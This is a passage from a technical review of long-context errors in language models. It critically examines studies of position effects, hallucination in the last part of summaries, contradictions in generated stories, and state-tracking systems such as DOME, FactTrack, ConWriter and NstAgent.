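Gemini and DeepSeek found nearly all stated facts at every depth. Claude Haiku still showed the U shape, and its accuracy on inferences fell to about 50 percent in the middle. GPT-5 mini dipped to about 80 percent on stated facts at the halfway point. Adding an instruction not to make anything up raised GPT-5 mini's score on unanswerable questions from 74 to 90 percent. But on the longest inputs, the same instruction lowered its score on stated facts from 89 to 72 percent, because the model often replied that the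 text didn't mention them.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the longest inputs in nine different patterns. They report a "distributional collapse", in which models fail because the evidence is dispersed. GPT-5 mini's results don't fit that description, because it found all ten facts when they were evenly spread and none in one pattern that clustered them around the centre. They calculate that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 90,000 trials, but they treat the ten answers as independent when all ten came from one reply. In that reply, the model also got all ten unanswerable questions right, so it may have just answered "not mentioned" 30 times. In another centre-heavy pattern, it found six facts. Each pattern was tested with only one quiz, which is too little evidence for a new kind of failure.

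The accuracy of some newer models still depends on where a problem appears in the prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, on school mathematics problems placed in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, Kimi K2.5 solved 40 percent and a Qwen model solved 4 percent. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. However, these tests moved the task rather than the evidence, so a model may fail because it doesn't recognise which part of the prompt to act on.

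*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani), a test that an industry-analysis website updated in August 2026, measures whether models invent evidence for a figure that a document doesn't contain. It uses material at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1 percent on average. If the three positions count equally, it scored at least 94 percent at each, so position can make little difference for this model on this task. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 81.4 percent, which is low enough that position could have a large effect.

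Position in the input is unlikely to explain error (a), the claim in the summary that the new north pump is in use. Pages 4 and 51 are 7 and 85 percent of the way through the engineers' report, so neither is near the middle. A model could find both pages and still not detect that one overrides the other.

### The last fifth of a summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each model wrote short summaries, for which the target was 100 to 200 words, and long ones, for which it was about 30 percent of the length of the source. Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five equal parts and split the sentences into atomic claims. Each claim's score was its highest entailment score against any single source sentence, as in SummaC. If $F_1$ to $F_5$ are the average scores of the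 five parts, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = 100\left(\frac{F_1+F_2+F_3+F_4}{4}-F_5\right)$$

A positive value means that the last part scores lower than the average of the others. For example, scores of 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 give a sensitivity of 10.8.

These are the paper's best-known figures, and its main text attributes them to Llama 3.1 8B with inputs of 8,000 tokens. But the appendix lists the same figures under GPT-4o mini, as it does for the other seven input lengths. The appendix lists separate figures for Llama, which start at 0.74 and end at 0.67, and a second appendix table repeats them. The main text probably names the wrong model. The table below uses the appendix figures, averaged over all eight input lengths.

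| Model | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Sensitivity, long summaries | Sensitivity, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

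GPT-4o mini's scores decline steadily, while Llama's stay level and then drop in the last part. Sensitivity is about the same for both, so it doesn't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one. On scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, Llama's last part also scored on average 5 to 8 points below the mean of the other parts. Mistral's long summaries show no steady decline.

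Yang and colleagues write that the problem becomes more severe in long summaries. On these averages, that is true of Llama and Qwen but not of GPT-4o mini or Mistral. GPT-4o mini's short summaries of 7,000-token texts average 172 words and have a sensitivity of 13, so the drop can occur even when the output is short.

The results also leave out some of the worst summaries. With longer inputs, the models often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and Yang and colleagues excluded those summaries to keep the comparison fair.

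### What could cause the drop

Human summaries might show the same pattern if writers put the main points first and the minor details last. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with the human-written reference summaries in CNN/DM. Llama's scores fell below 0.6 in the final part, while the human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and then recovered. But the CNN/DM references are lists of highlights that accompanied the articles, so they seldom end with a general conclusion, whereas model summaries often do.

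Yang and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence of a summary were nearly four times as high as for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, the weights were similar for all three. They infer that models hallucinate more when they rely on what they have already written instead of the source. But they compared only two models, and many other differences between the two could be responsible. A last sentence that recaps the summary would also draw heavily on earlier sentences, whether or not it was true.

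Another possible cause is that the model runs out of things to say. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025; not the group behind MontageLie) studied models that describe images, which tend to invent objects late in a description. The invented objects appeared earlier when the researchers cropped the image to about a third of its area, and also when they supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. They argue that a model first names what it recognises and then fills out its answer with guesses. The summarising models may also have run out of things to say, since the prompt for a 7,000-token source asked for 1,400 to 1,750 words and the four models averaged only 750 to 925.

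Best-match scoring could also produce a drop without any extra errors, because it penalises true sentences that combine several passages. The water-plant summary might end, "Over the year, the plant had trouble with both old and new equipment." This is true, but no single source sentence entails it.

A few true but general sentences would be enough to lower the last part's score. In a 45-sentence summary split into five equal parts, the last part has nine sentences. If the first four parts average 0.76 and seven sentences in the last part do too, two general sentences that score 0.2 each would lower the last part's average to 0.64. This would explain why short summaries show the drop too, and why Llama's scores fall only at the end. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini's scores decline from the second part onwards, or why Mistral's long summaries score as well at the end as at the beginning.

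To test whether the rise in late errors is real or a product of the scoring, someone who has the whole source would have to judge every sentence and record how many source passages are needed to verify it. Early and late sentences that need the same number of passages could then be compared. If the late ones are still wrong more often, the models do make more mistakes towards the end. If the difference disappears, the score was penalising sentences that combine information from several passages.

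Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check each sentence of Llama's long Wikipedia summaries against the source context. GPT-4 rated 79 to 87 percent of the content as faithful, with no decline as the inputs grew. The paper reports only totals, but sorting the same verdicts by position in the summary would partially test whether the last fifth still looks worse.

### Four attempted remedies

Yang and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the drop in Llama's summaries of 7,000-token texts:

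- BooookScore splits the source into chunks of 2,048 tokens, summarises each one and merges the results.
- MInference computes only part of the attention weights, mainly to save time.
- LongWriter is a version of Llama trained to write long texts.
- AdaCAD changes how the model chooses each token, giving more weight to the supplied text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

| Method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average | Sensitivity |
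|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 10.3 |
| BooookScore | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 15.8 |

BooookScore has the lowest sensitivity and AdaCAD the highest, although their average scores are the same. AdaCAD improved the first four parts but not the last, and this unevenness raises its sensitivity, which is treated as a worse result. The five individual scores are therefore a better basis for choosing a method than sensitivity alone.

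BooookScore's result fits both explanations of the drop. Summarising in chunks keeps each sentence close to its source, which may prevent errors. It also produces sentences that draw on a single passage, which best-match scoring favours. But chunking would put pages 4 and 51 in different chunks, and the merging step could correct error (a) only if both chunk summaries mentioned the pump.

### Contradictions in stories

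ConStory-Bench shows a different pattern. For each contradiction, Li and colleagues recorded where the story establishes a fact and where it contradicts it, as percentages of the story's length. These are the averages for seven of the 19 subtypes.

| Contradiction about | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and seasons | 23% | 49% | 30% |
| Numbers | 23% | 41% | 24% |
| Rules of the story's world | 24% | 39% | 23% |
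| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| A character's memory | 22% | 38% | 25% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% |
| Narrative perspective | 14% | 12% | 5% |

In a story of 10,000 words, the average geographical contradiction is about 3,100 words from the fact it conflicts with. Switches of perspective, such as from "I" to "he", mostly happen within a few hundred words.

The average positions Li and colleagues report don't establish their conclusion that contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 percent of the way through a story. Four contradictions at 10, 20, 30 and 100 percent average 40 percent, though none falls in that range. Most of the averages in the table are also below 40 percent or just above it. Averages for individual models can differ a lot, but some rest on few cases. GPT-5's contradictions about dates came 91 percent of the way through on average, but it made only about 40 timeline errors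 of any kind in nearly 2,000 stories.

The averages are lower than they would be if any two passages in a story were equally likely to conflict. In that case, the later passage would be two thirds of the way through on average, because late passages have more text to contradict. Stories may contain more contradictions early on because most of their names, dates and rules first appear there. But the checker might also report early contradictions more reliably than late ones. Li and colleagues could test this by calculating recall for each part of the story, using the 1,000 errors they planted.

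The number of reported errors also grows roughly in proportion to length, even though doubling a story's length quadruples the pairs of passages that could conflict. Late chapters may rarely return to early details, or the checker may miss more errors in longer stories, as Wan and Chen's judge did.

Li and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model's own uncertainty. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each candidate. The entropy of these probabilities is

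$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

In stories by a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, token entropy averaged 19 percent higher in passages with errors than overall (1.28 bits compared with 1.07 bits). For a 30-billion-parameter model, the difference was 12 percent. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four has 2 bits.

One proposal is for a writing system to check its text whenever entropy passes a threshold. Average entropies don't show how many false alarms this would cause. Contradictions often involve names, numbers and dates, which are hard to predict even when they are right, so the difference in entropy between contradictory and correct passages may partly reflect what the passages are about. A fairer comparison would use correct passages with as many names and numbers.

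The summary and story results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A summary can misstate its source in the first sentence, but a story has to establish something before it can contradict itself. Yang and colleagues compare average scores in five parts of a text, while Li and colleagues average the positions of reported errors. Summaries also often end with general conclusions, which are hard to match to one source sentence, whereas the end of a story may introduce few new details that could conflict with earlier ones.

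### Errors carried forward

A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own mistakes, so one error can lead to others that are consistent with it. Suppose a model would otherwise make one error per 100 sentences, but each error raises the chance of another in every later sentence by half a percentage point. In a 250-sentence summary, it would make about five errors instead of two or three, and the last fifth would contain nearly three times as many as the first.

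*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge with web access checks that the source exists and supports the claim. HalluHard therefore measures factuality rather than faithfulness to a supplied text. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60 percent without web search and 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 54 and 38 percent, respectively.

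In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose from one answer to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, the share of wrong references from the first answer that appeared again later ranged from 3.7 percent for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5 percent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Over all seven models, it was 137 of 1,860, or 7 percent.

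Direct repetition therefore explains only a small part of the errors in later answers. An early mistake can also lead to new ones without reappearing, which this count does not include. But the rate may also rise because the follow-up questions are harder. Fan and colleagues found that models struggle with obscure facts, and a follow-up question about a research paper is likely to ask for more detail than the opening one. In programming, where follow-ups usually narrow the task, the rate fell. Correcting the first answer before asking the same follow-up question would show how much of the rise comes from earlier mistakes.

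Carrying errors forward could also help explain why summaries and stories differ. If a summary repeats error (a) in ten sentences, a checker that compares it with the source can count ten errors. A checker that looks only for contradictions finds none, because the ten sentences agree. Error (d), the contradiction about night staff, involves the opposite problem, because the model took too little account of sentence 12 when it wrote sentence 240. Making a model rely less on its own earlier text might therefore reduce errors like (a) late in a summary but make errors like (d) more common.

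## Keeping track of context while writing

The model might have avoided error (d), the contradiction about night staff in the water-plant summary, if its prompt for the later passage had included a note about who is on site. State tracking means keeping such notes as an explicit record of what the text has established, updating the record as the text grows, and using it to write the next part.

Most tests of state tracking use stories, so the next example is an invented one, a long mystery novel. In Chapter 3, Nora gives her brother Tom the only key to her clock repair workshop, and he takes a train to the coast. In Chapter 9, she needs to get into the workshop at night. A model writing Chapter 9 has to take into account that she can't unlock the door.

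### What a writing system can store

The simplest record is an outline that the model writes before the first chapter. Many systems also keep a summary that a model rewrites after every chapter, or retrieve passages from earlier chapters. Four newer systems keep more structured records. DOME stores facts in a knowledge graph (Wang, Hu and colleagues, *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, 2024). FactTrack records the period in which each fact is true (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). ConWriter checks each scene before adding it to the record (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). NstAgent keeps separate lists of characters, events and unresolved plot points (Wan and Chen).

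| Design | What it stores | How the record changes | What the model gets when it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outline | The plan | It doesn't | The whole plan |
| Rolling summary | A summary in prose | A model rewrites all of it after each chapter | The whole summary |
| Retrieval | The earlier text | It grows with each chapter | Passages that match a query |
| DOME | Short facts with chapter numbers | A model adds new facts | Facts that a program looks up and a model filters |
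| FactTrack | Facts with start and end times | A new fact can end an old one | Nothing in the published tests, which only check finished outlines |
| ConWriter | Fixed requirements, plus events, relations and the state of each character or object | A scene adds to it only after passing checks | Entries that a program selects by fixed rules |
| NstAgent | Character snapshots, past events, open obligations | A model replaces, adds or removes single entries | The whole record, plus any earlier chapters it chooses to consult |

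An outline can't contain details that the model invents while writing, such as which character has a key. Models also drift from their outlines. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scored how closely chapters followed their plans on 360 prompts. The score was 65.4 percent for Chapter 2 and 50.8 percent for the last chapter, with a low of 37.2 percent in between. Leaving out a planned event causes a contradiction when a later chapter follows the plan and refers to the event.

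A rolling summary can record details invented for the story, but each rewrite may lose or change them. In one of the stories Wan and Chen examined, a magic stone sings when it meets a chosen hero, and does so in Chapters 2 and 3. By Chapter 8, the summary describes the stone as pulsing and humming and states that it has never sung for the protagonist. Chapter 8 then has the stone sing and presents this as the first time since an event that came before those meetings. The summary was 2,644 words long by then and had no word limit, so lack of space was not the cause.

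In another story, only people born before 1991 can safely watch a certain videotape, so birth dates matter to the plot. A personnel file in Chapter 2 gives one man's birthday as 14 March 1994. The summary later gives it as 17 October, and Chapter 36 repeats the wrong date.

### A graph of facts

DOME starts with a rough outline in five stages, from exposition to resolution. It expands each stage into three detailed points only when the writing reaches that stage, so the plan can adapt to what the model has already written. After each new part, a language model turns its sentences into four-part facts, such as (Nora, gives the key to, Tom, 3), where 3 is the chapter number. Before the next part, a program looks up stored facts about the people and things in the outline. A language model then scores each fact for relevance, and the most relevant ones go into the prompt.

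Wang, Hu and colleagues tested DOME on 20 stories averaging about 7,100 words. With the graph, 0.56 percent of stored facts conflicted with others, compared with 4.52 percent without it. This 88 percent reduction overstates the graph's benefit because the version without it relied on the chat history, which they had limited to two rounds to save computing power, so it had access to little of the earlier story. The measure also counts only conflicts between facts that the extraction step recorded.

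In Wan and Chen's tests, DOME did worse than no tracking. For 10,000-word stories, their judge flagged 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer and 11.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 9.3 and 8.0 when the same models wrote the whole story in one call. DOME's stories came from only 20 of the 100 prompts, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. DOME may have done worse because its developers wrote its prompts for older models, and they recommend redesigning them for others.

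DOME's computing requirements are hard to establish. Its developers report about 200 calls to a language model and four hours for a 7,000-word story. Wan and Chen counted about 3,500 calls for 10,000 words, most of them for maintaining and searching the graph. Li, Yang and colleagues counted only 16 to 32 calls for stories of about 12,000 words. Writing 15 parts, five detailed outlines and one rough outline takes 21 calls, which leaves at most 11 for the graph. Either their count omits most of the graph's calls or they ran a reduced version of DOME.

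### Facts that stop being true

DOME labels each fact with the number of the chapter that stated it, but doesn't record how long the fact stayed true. FactTrack also records when a fact stops being true. It splits each event into pre-facts, which are true until the event, and post-facts, which are true from then on.

Suppose an outline of the water plant's year has three events. In March, the plant installs the new north pump, and one post-fact is "The new north pump is in use." In September, the plant reinstalls the old pump. The post-fact "The old north pump is in use" contradicts the one from March, so FactTrack ends the March fact in September. It reports no error, because a plant can change which pump it uses. In November, an engineer switches off the new north pump for cleaning. This event has the pre-fact "The new north pump is in use", which contradicts the September post-fact, so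 FactTrack reports the pair.

More precisely, let the pre-fact of the later event hold over the interval $(l_1, r_1]$ and the post-fact of the earlier event over $[l_2, r_2)$. FactTrack reports a contradiction if an entailment model finds that the two conflict and if

$$l_1 \le l_2 \le r_1 \le r_2$$

The condition requires both facts to hold when the earlier event ends and when the later one begins. Detecting error (a) requires this kind of reasoning, because the September information overrides the March information. But FactTrack takes the order of events from their place in the outline, so it would need the engineers' report to be in chronological order.

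Lyu and colleagues tested FactTrack as a detector on 90 story outlines, each with 39 events and about 2,500 words. GPT-4 then scored pairs of events from 1 to 5 for how clearly they contradicted or repeated each other. Random pairs averaged 1.62. Pairs that GPT-4 found by searching the whole outline averaged 2.86, and the 300 pairs that FactTrack, also using GPT-4, flagged most confidently averaged 3.13. Lyu and colleagues estimate that 123 of those 300 were real contradictions, compared with 46 of the 298 from the whole-outline search.

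The 300 pairs, however, were a small selection from the 8,883 that FactTrack had flagged. That is about 99 pairs per outline, while Lyu and colleagues estimate that an outline contains three to five clear contradictions. They also tested a version that treats every fact as permanently valid. Its average score was 0.02 to 0.03 points lower, far less than the error margins of 0.07 or more that they give for their main results. The time limits are the most distinctive part of FactTrack, but this test gives little evidence that they help.

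FactTrack with GPT-4o-mini had 63 percent recall and 53 percent precision on ContraDoc, the collection of self-contradictory documents. GPT-4o-mini alone had 6 percent recall and 89 percent precision. If half the test documents contain a contradiction, FactTrack flagged 63 percent of those and about 56 percent of the consistent ones, which is not much better than guessing.

FactTrack could also check an outline while a model is writing it. Lyu and colleagues built a version that rewrites faulty events, but they judged it only by reading examples.

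### Checking a scene before recording it

ConWriter writes one scene at a time. Before each scene, it makes three lists: conditions that must already hold, changes the scene must make, and changes it must not make. For Nora's night visit, the first list could include "Tom has the only key", the second "Nora is inside the workshop" and the third "Nora unlocks the door". If the draft has her turn a key in the lock, the check fails, and ConWriter has the model rewrite the faulty sentences. Only a scene that passes can change the record, so fewer mistakes should reach later scenes.

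ConWriter also does extra checks on scenes where the model seemed uncertain. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, ConWriter estimates uncertainty from word variety and punctuation density, which seems a weak substitute.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench with three language models, using o4-mini as the judge. The table gives error density (reported errors per 10,000 words), averaged over the three models.

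| Minimum length in words | One model writing directly | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

ConWriter's advantage over direct writing in error density shrinks from 86 percent at 3,000 words to 51 percent at 12,000. The error counts are small. At 12,000 words, the judge reported about 26 errors in the 60 directly written stories and about 14 in ConWriter's 60. ConWriter's stories were also about a quarter longer, which by itself lowers their error density.

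In 3,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the changing part of the record raised the density from 0.13 to 0.75, and removing the checks raised it to 0.68. But the stories written without these parts were about twice as long as the others, so length may account for some of the increase.

The checks can also cause problems. GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix the errors that ConWriter reported, or fixed them and then missed the required length. Li, Yang and colleagues could get reliable results for GPT-5 only at 3,000 words. ConWriter also used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing, depending on the model.

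### How NstAgent works

NstAgent begins with an outline that gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. The outline never changes. For each chapter, the model receives the original prompt, the outline and the current state, but none of the earlier text. It then goes through these steps:

1. Consult earlier chapters if necessary. The read tool returns a whole chapter, and the search tool returns up to eight short passages that match the words of a query.
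2. Write the chapter. A program rejects it if its length is more than 20 percent off the target.
3. Correct any inconsistency. The correct tool replaces an exact piece of text in the new chapter or an earlier one.
4. Update the state once.

The model can use the read and correct tools up to three times each per chapter, and the search tool up to five times.

Let $s_{t-1}$ be the state before chapter $t$. After writing the chapter, the model submits an update $u_t$, and a program applies it to get the new state:

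$$s_t = \text{apply}(u_t,\, s_{t-1})$$

The state has three parts. $C$ holds a snapshot of each character, with location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. $P$ holds past events that may matter later and that the outline doesn't already mention. $F$ holds open obligations, such as an unanswered question or a promised meeting. Wan and Chen give each part its own rule:

$$C_t = \text{replace}(C_{t-1},\, C_{\text{new}})$$

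$$P_t = P_{t-1} \cup P_{\text{new}}$$

$$F_t = (F_{t-1} \cup F_{\text{new}}) \setminus F_{\text{done}}$$

Under the first rule, a character's new snapshot replaces the old one, and a new character gets a first snapshot. The program adds new events to the list of past events and new obligations to the list of open ones. It also removes the obligations that the chapter has fulfilled.

### One update

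In Chapter 3 of the novel, Nora reads a letter she has been avoiding since Chapter 1, then sees Tom off at the station. She gives him the only key to the workshop, and he promises to post it back.

| Part of the state | Before Chapter 3 | Update | After Chapter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Nora: in her workshop, has the only key. Tom: staying with Nora | Replace both snapshots | Nora: at the station, has no key. Tom: on a train to the coast, has the only key |
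| Past events | The town clock stopped on the night of the flood | Add "Nora gave Tom the only workshop key" | Both events |
| Open obligations | Nora must read the letter | Remove the letter, add "Tom must return the key" | Tom must return the key |

Nothing happens to the key in Chapters 4 to 8, so no update changes the wording of the past event or the obligation. The prompt for Chapter 9 includes both, so the model can have Nora break a window or wait for the post.

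A rolling summary could lose the fact that Tom has the only key to the workshop, even if every sentence in the summary is true. After Chapter 3, it might read, "Nora gives Tom the only key to the workshop, and he leaves for the coast." After Chapter 5, this could become "Tom has gone to the coast with a workshop key", and after Chapter 8, "Tom is still on the coast." Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before. But the first rewrite omits the word "only" and the second no longer mentions the key, so the model that writes Chapter 9 may have Nora unlock the workshop door.

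### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with a rolling summary on the same outlines and models. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every reported instance. For stories longer than 10,000 words, the judge counted errors only in about the last 10,000 words.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
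|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.70 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

At 100,000 words, NstAgent had 39 percent fewer reported contradictions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23 percent fewer with Luna. At 10,000 words, the two methods performed equally well on Luna, the stronger model. A capable model can apparently fit most of what matters in a story of that length into a summary. The longest stories came from 50 prompts rather than 100, but the pattern was similar when Wan and Chen compared all lengths on the same 50.

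The result for Luna depends partly on how the judge's reports are counted. If each subtype counts only once per story, the densities at 100,000 words are 5.77 for the summary and 4.89 for NstAgent, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A snapshot also doesn't always reduce errors in the facts one would expect it to preserve. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, errors about names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, and errors about appearance fell by half. With Luna, neither rate changed by more than 0.01. Luna's improvement came from fewer errors of other types, such as those about what characters remember and about quantities.

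NstAgent still leaves many errors. Its density of about 7 means roughly seven reported contradictions in the last four chapters of a 40-chapter novel, although some are false alarms or duplicates.

### Notes or rereading

To find out which parts of NstAgent matter, Wan and Chen removed them one at a time in 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Subtypes per 10,000 words | Reads and searches per story |
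|---|---|---|---|
| Full NstAgent | 8.35 | 5.38 | 31 |
| Without the state | 9.40 | 5.90 | 53 |
| Without the read, search and correct tools | 9.79 | 6.58 | None |
| Rolling summary | 10.92 | 6.76 | None |

The state and the tools both help. Without the state, the model consulted earlier chapters far more often but still left more plot threads unfinished. Without the tools, it made more errors about time and factual details, where the exact earlier wording matters.

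Wan and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from tracking the state, because Luna gains from NstAgent although it hardly ever searches, and because NstAgent without the tools still does better than a rolling summary. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the tools without the state did slightly better than the state without the tools. By the subtype count, the tools alone provided 62 percent of the full system's improvement over the summary, while the state alone provided only 13 percent. Luna also uses the read tool about seven times per 20,000-word story. For some models, being able to reread the text may matter at least as much as tracking the state.

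NstAgent and the rolling summary cost about the same. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word story took 259 calls and cost $1.32 with NstAgent, compared with 171 calls and $1.39 with the rolling summary. NstAgent sends much more text to the model, but about 60 percent of it repeats earlier prompts, and the provider charges about a thirtieth of the normal price for repeated text. Without that discount, the NstAgent story would cost $2.28. A 10,000-word story cost $0.17 with NstAgent, $0.76 with DOME and $0.02 when the model wrote it in one call.

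The state can become long because past events are never removed. At the end of one story of 110,700 words, it contained 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open obligations, and took up about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length. The model has to relate the right entries in it, as it would in any other long text.

### What tracking cannot fix

A false entry can spread through the rest of a story. In a horror story that Luna wrote with NstAgent, the bishop who ordered an exorcism is called Armitage in Chapter 0 and Haldane in Chapter 4. The model recorded the name Haldane as part of a past event, and all later chapters that name the bishop use it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version with a rolling summary. Wan and Chen were looking for the worst case at that length, so this story is not typical.

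The correct tool could have repaired the name, but the models used it only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average. Wan and Chen suggest checking every new entry against the chapters. ConWriter similarly checks a scene before recording it, although its checks also depend on a language model and on what is already in the record.

Training may help too. Wan and Chen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with rewards that depended half on the accuracy of its state updates and half on the chapter. After 48 training steps, the density of contradictions in its 10,000-word stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1. They did only one training run and tested the model on 20 prompts.

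An unrecorded detail is also lost unless the model happens to look it up. When the model writes Chapter 3, it has to guess whether the key will matter in Chapter 9. Snapshots add another risk because each new one completely replaces the last. If Nora burns her hand in Chapter 4 and the snapshot after Chapter 5 doesn't mention it, the burn disappears from the record, just as it could from a summary. The search tool can find the passage again, but only if the model searches and its query shares words with the passage.

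How well these systems score depends on the judge. DOME had the fewest conflicts in its developers' tests and the most in Wan and Chen's. Wan and Chen's evaluation used no human readers. Any bias of their judge towards its own model family should not favour NstAgent much over the rolling summary, because both used the same writing models.

### Reports that cite sources

Each section of a research report has to be consistent with the earlier sections and with the report's sources. *ReportLogic* (2026), a benchmark for the logical quality of such reports, found that poorly ranked ones contradicted themselves across sections. Words such as "however" often made these reports read smoothly, even where one paragraph didn't follow from the last.

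*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that machine-written drafts about drugs used several names for one compound, such as "GIPR agonist" and "GIP receptor analogue", and randomly varied the order of species and the way doses were presented. The different names make contradictions harder to find, because two conflicting statements may seem to be about different compounds.

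Many report-writing systems restrict each section to its own evidence. In *WebWeaver* (2025), each section of the outline cites items in an evidence store, and the model retrieves only those items for that section. *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (2026) applies the same restriction to a graph that links claims to evidence. *VeriTrace* (2026) also plans the sections in order and tells the model to skip any finding that an earlier section covers.

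These restrictions make it harder to cite the wrong source, but they can separate evidence that belongs together. Suppose a system writes a long report on the water plant. It receives page 4 of the engineers' report for the section on equipment and page 51 for the section on breakdowns. The first section says that the new north pump is in use, and the second says that the plant sent it back. Checking each claim against its citation would not reveal the contradiction, because both citations are accurate.

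Other systems give the model some of the report so far. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) provides a summary of previous sections and the end of the last one, so it can lose details just as a rolling summary of a story can. *Nomad* (2026) provides the text written so far and audits the citations afterwards. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) adds a different kind of record by instructing the model to cross-check its sources and note any conflicts between them or gaps in the evidence. If the model also compared distant pages of a single source, such a record could expose the disagreement about the pump.

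A record of earlier conclusions is unreliable if the conclusions are wrong. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that research agents frequently oversimplify or draw conclusions that the cited evidence doesn't support. If such a conclusion enters the record, later sections can repeat it, as the later chapters of the horror story repeated the bishop's new name. Storing the source and date with each fact would let the model go back to the evidence and use the dates to tell that September's information overrides March's.

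These designs are reasonable, but describing a design doesn't show that it reduces contradictions. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, concluded that few methods could model consistency across several documents. An evaluation would also have to count both contradictions and claims that the sources don't support. *TVIR* (2026) instructs its judge to check only whether a report contradicts itself and to ignore citation problems and factual accuracy, so the judge would pass a report that consistently repeated error (a). Researchers could adapt Wan and Chen's comparison by having a model write the same report from the same outline and evidence, once with a rolling summary and once with a record of dated facts, then counting both kinds of error.
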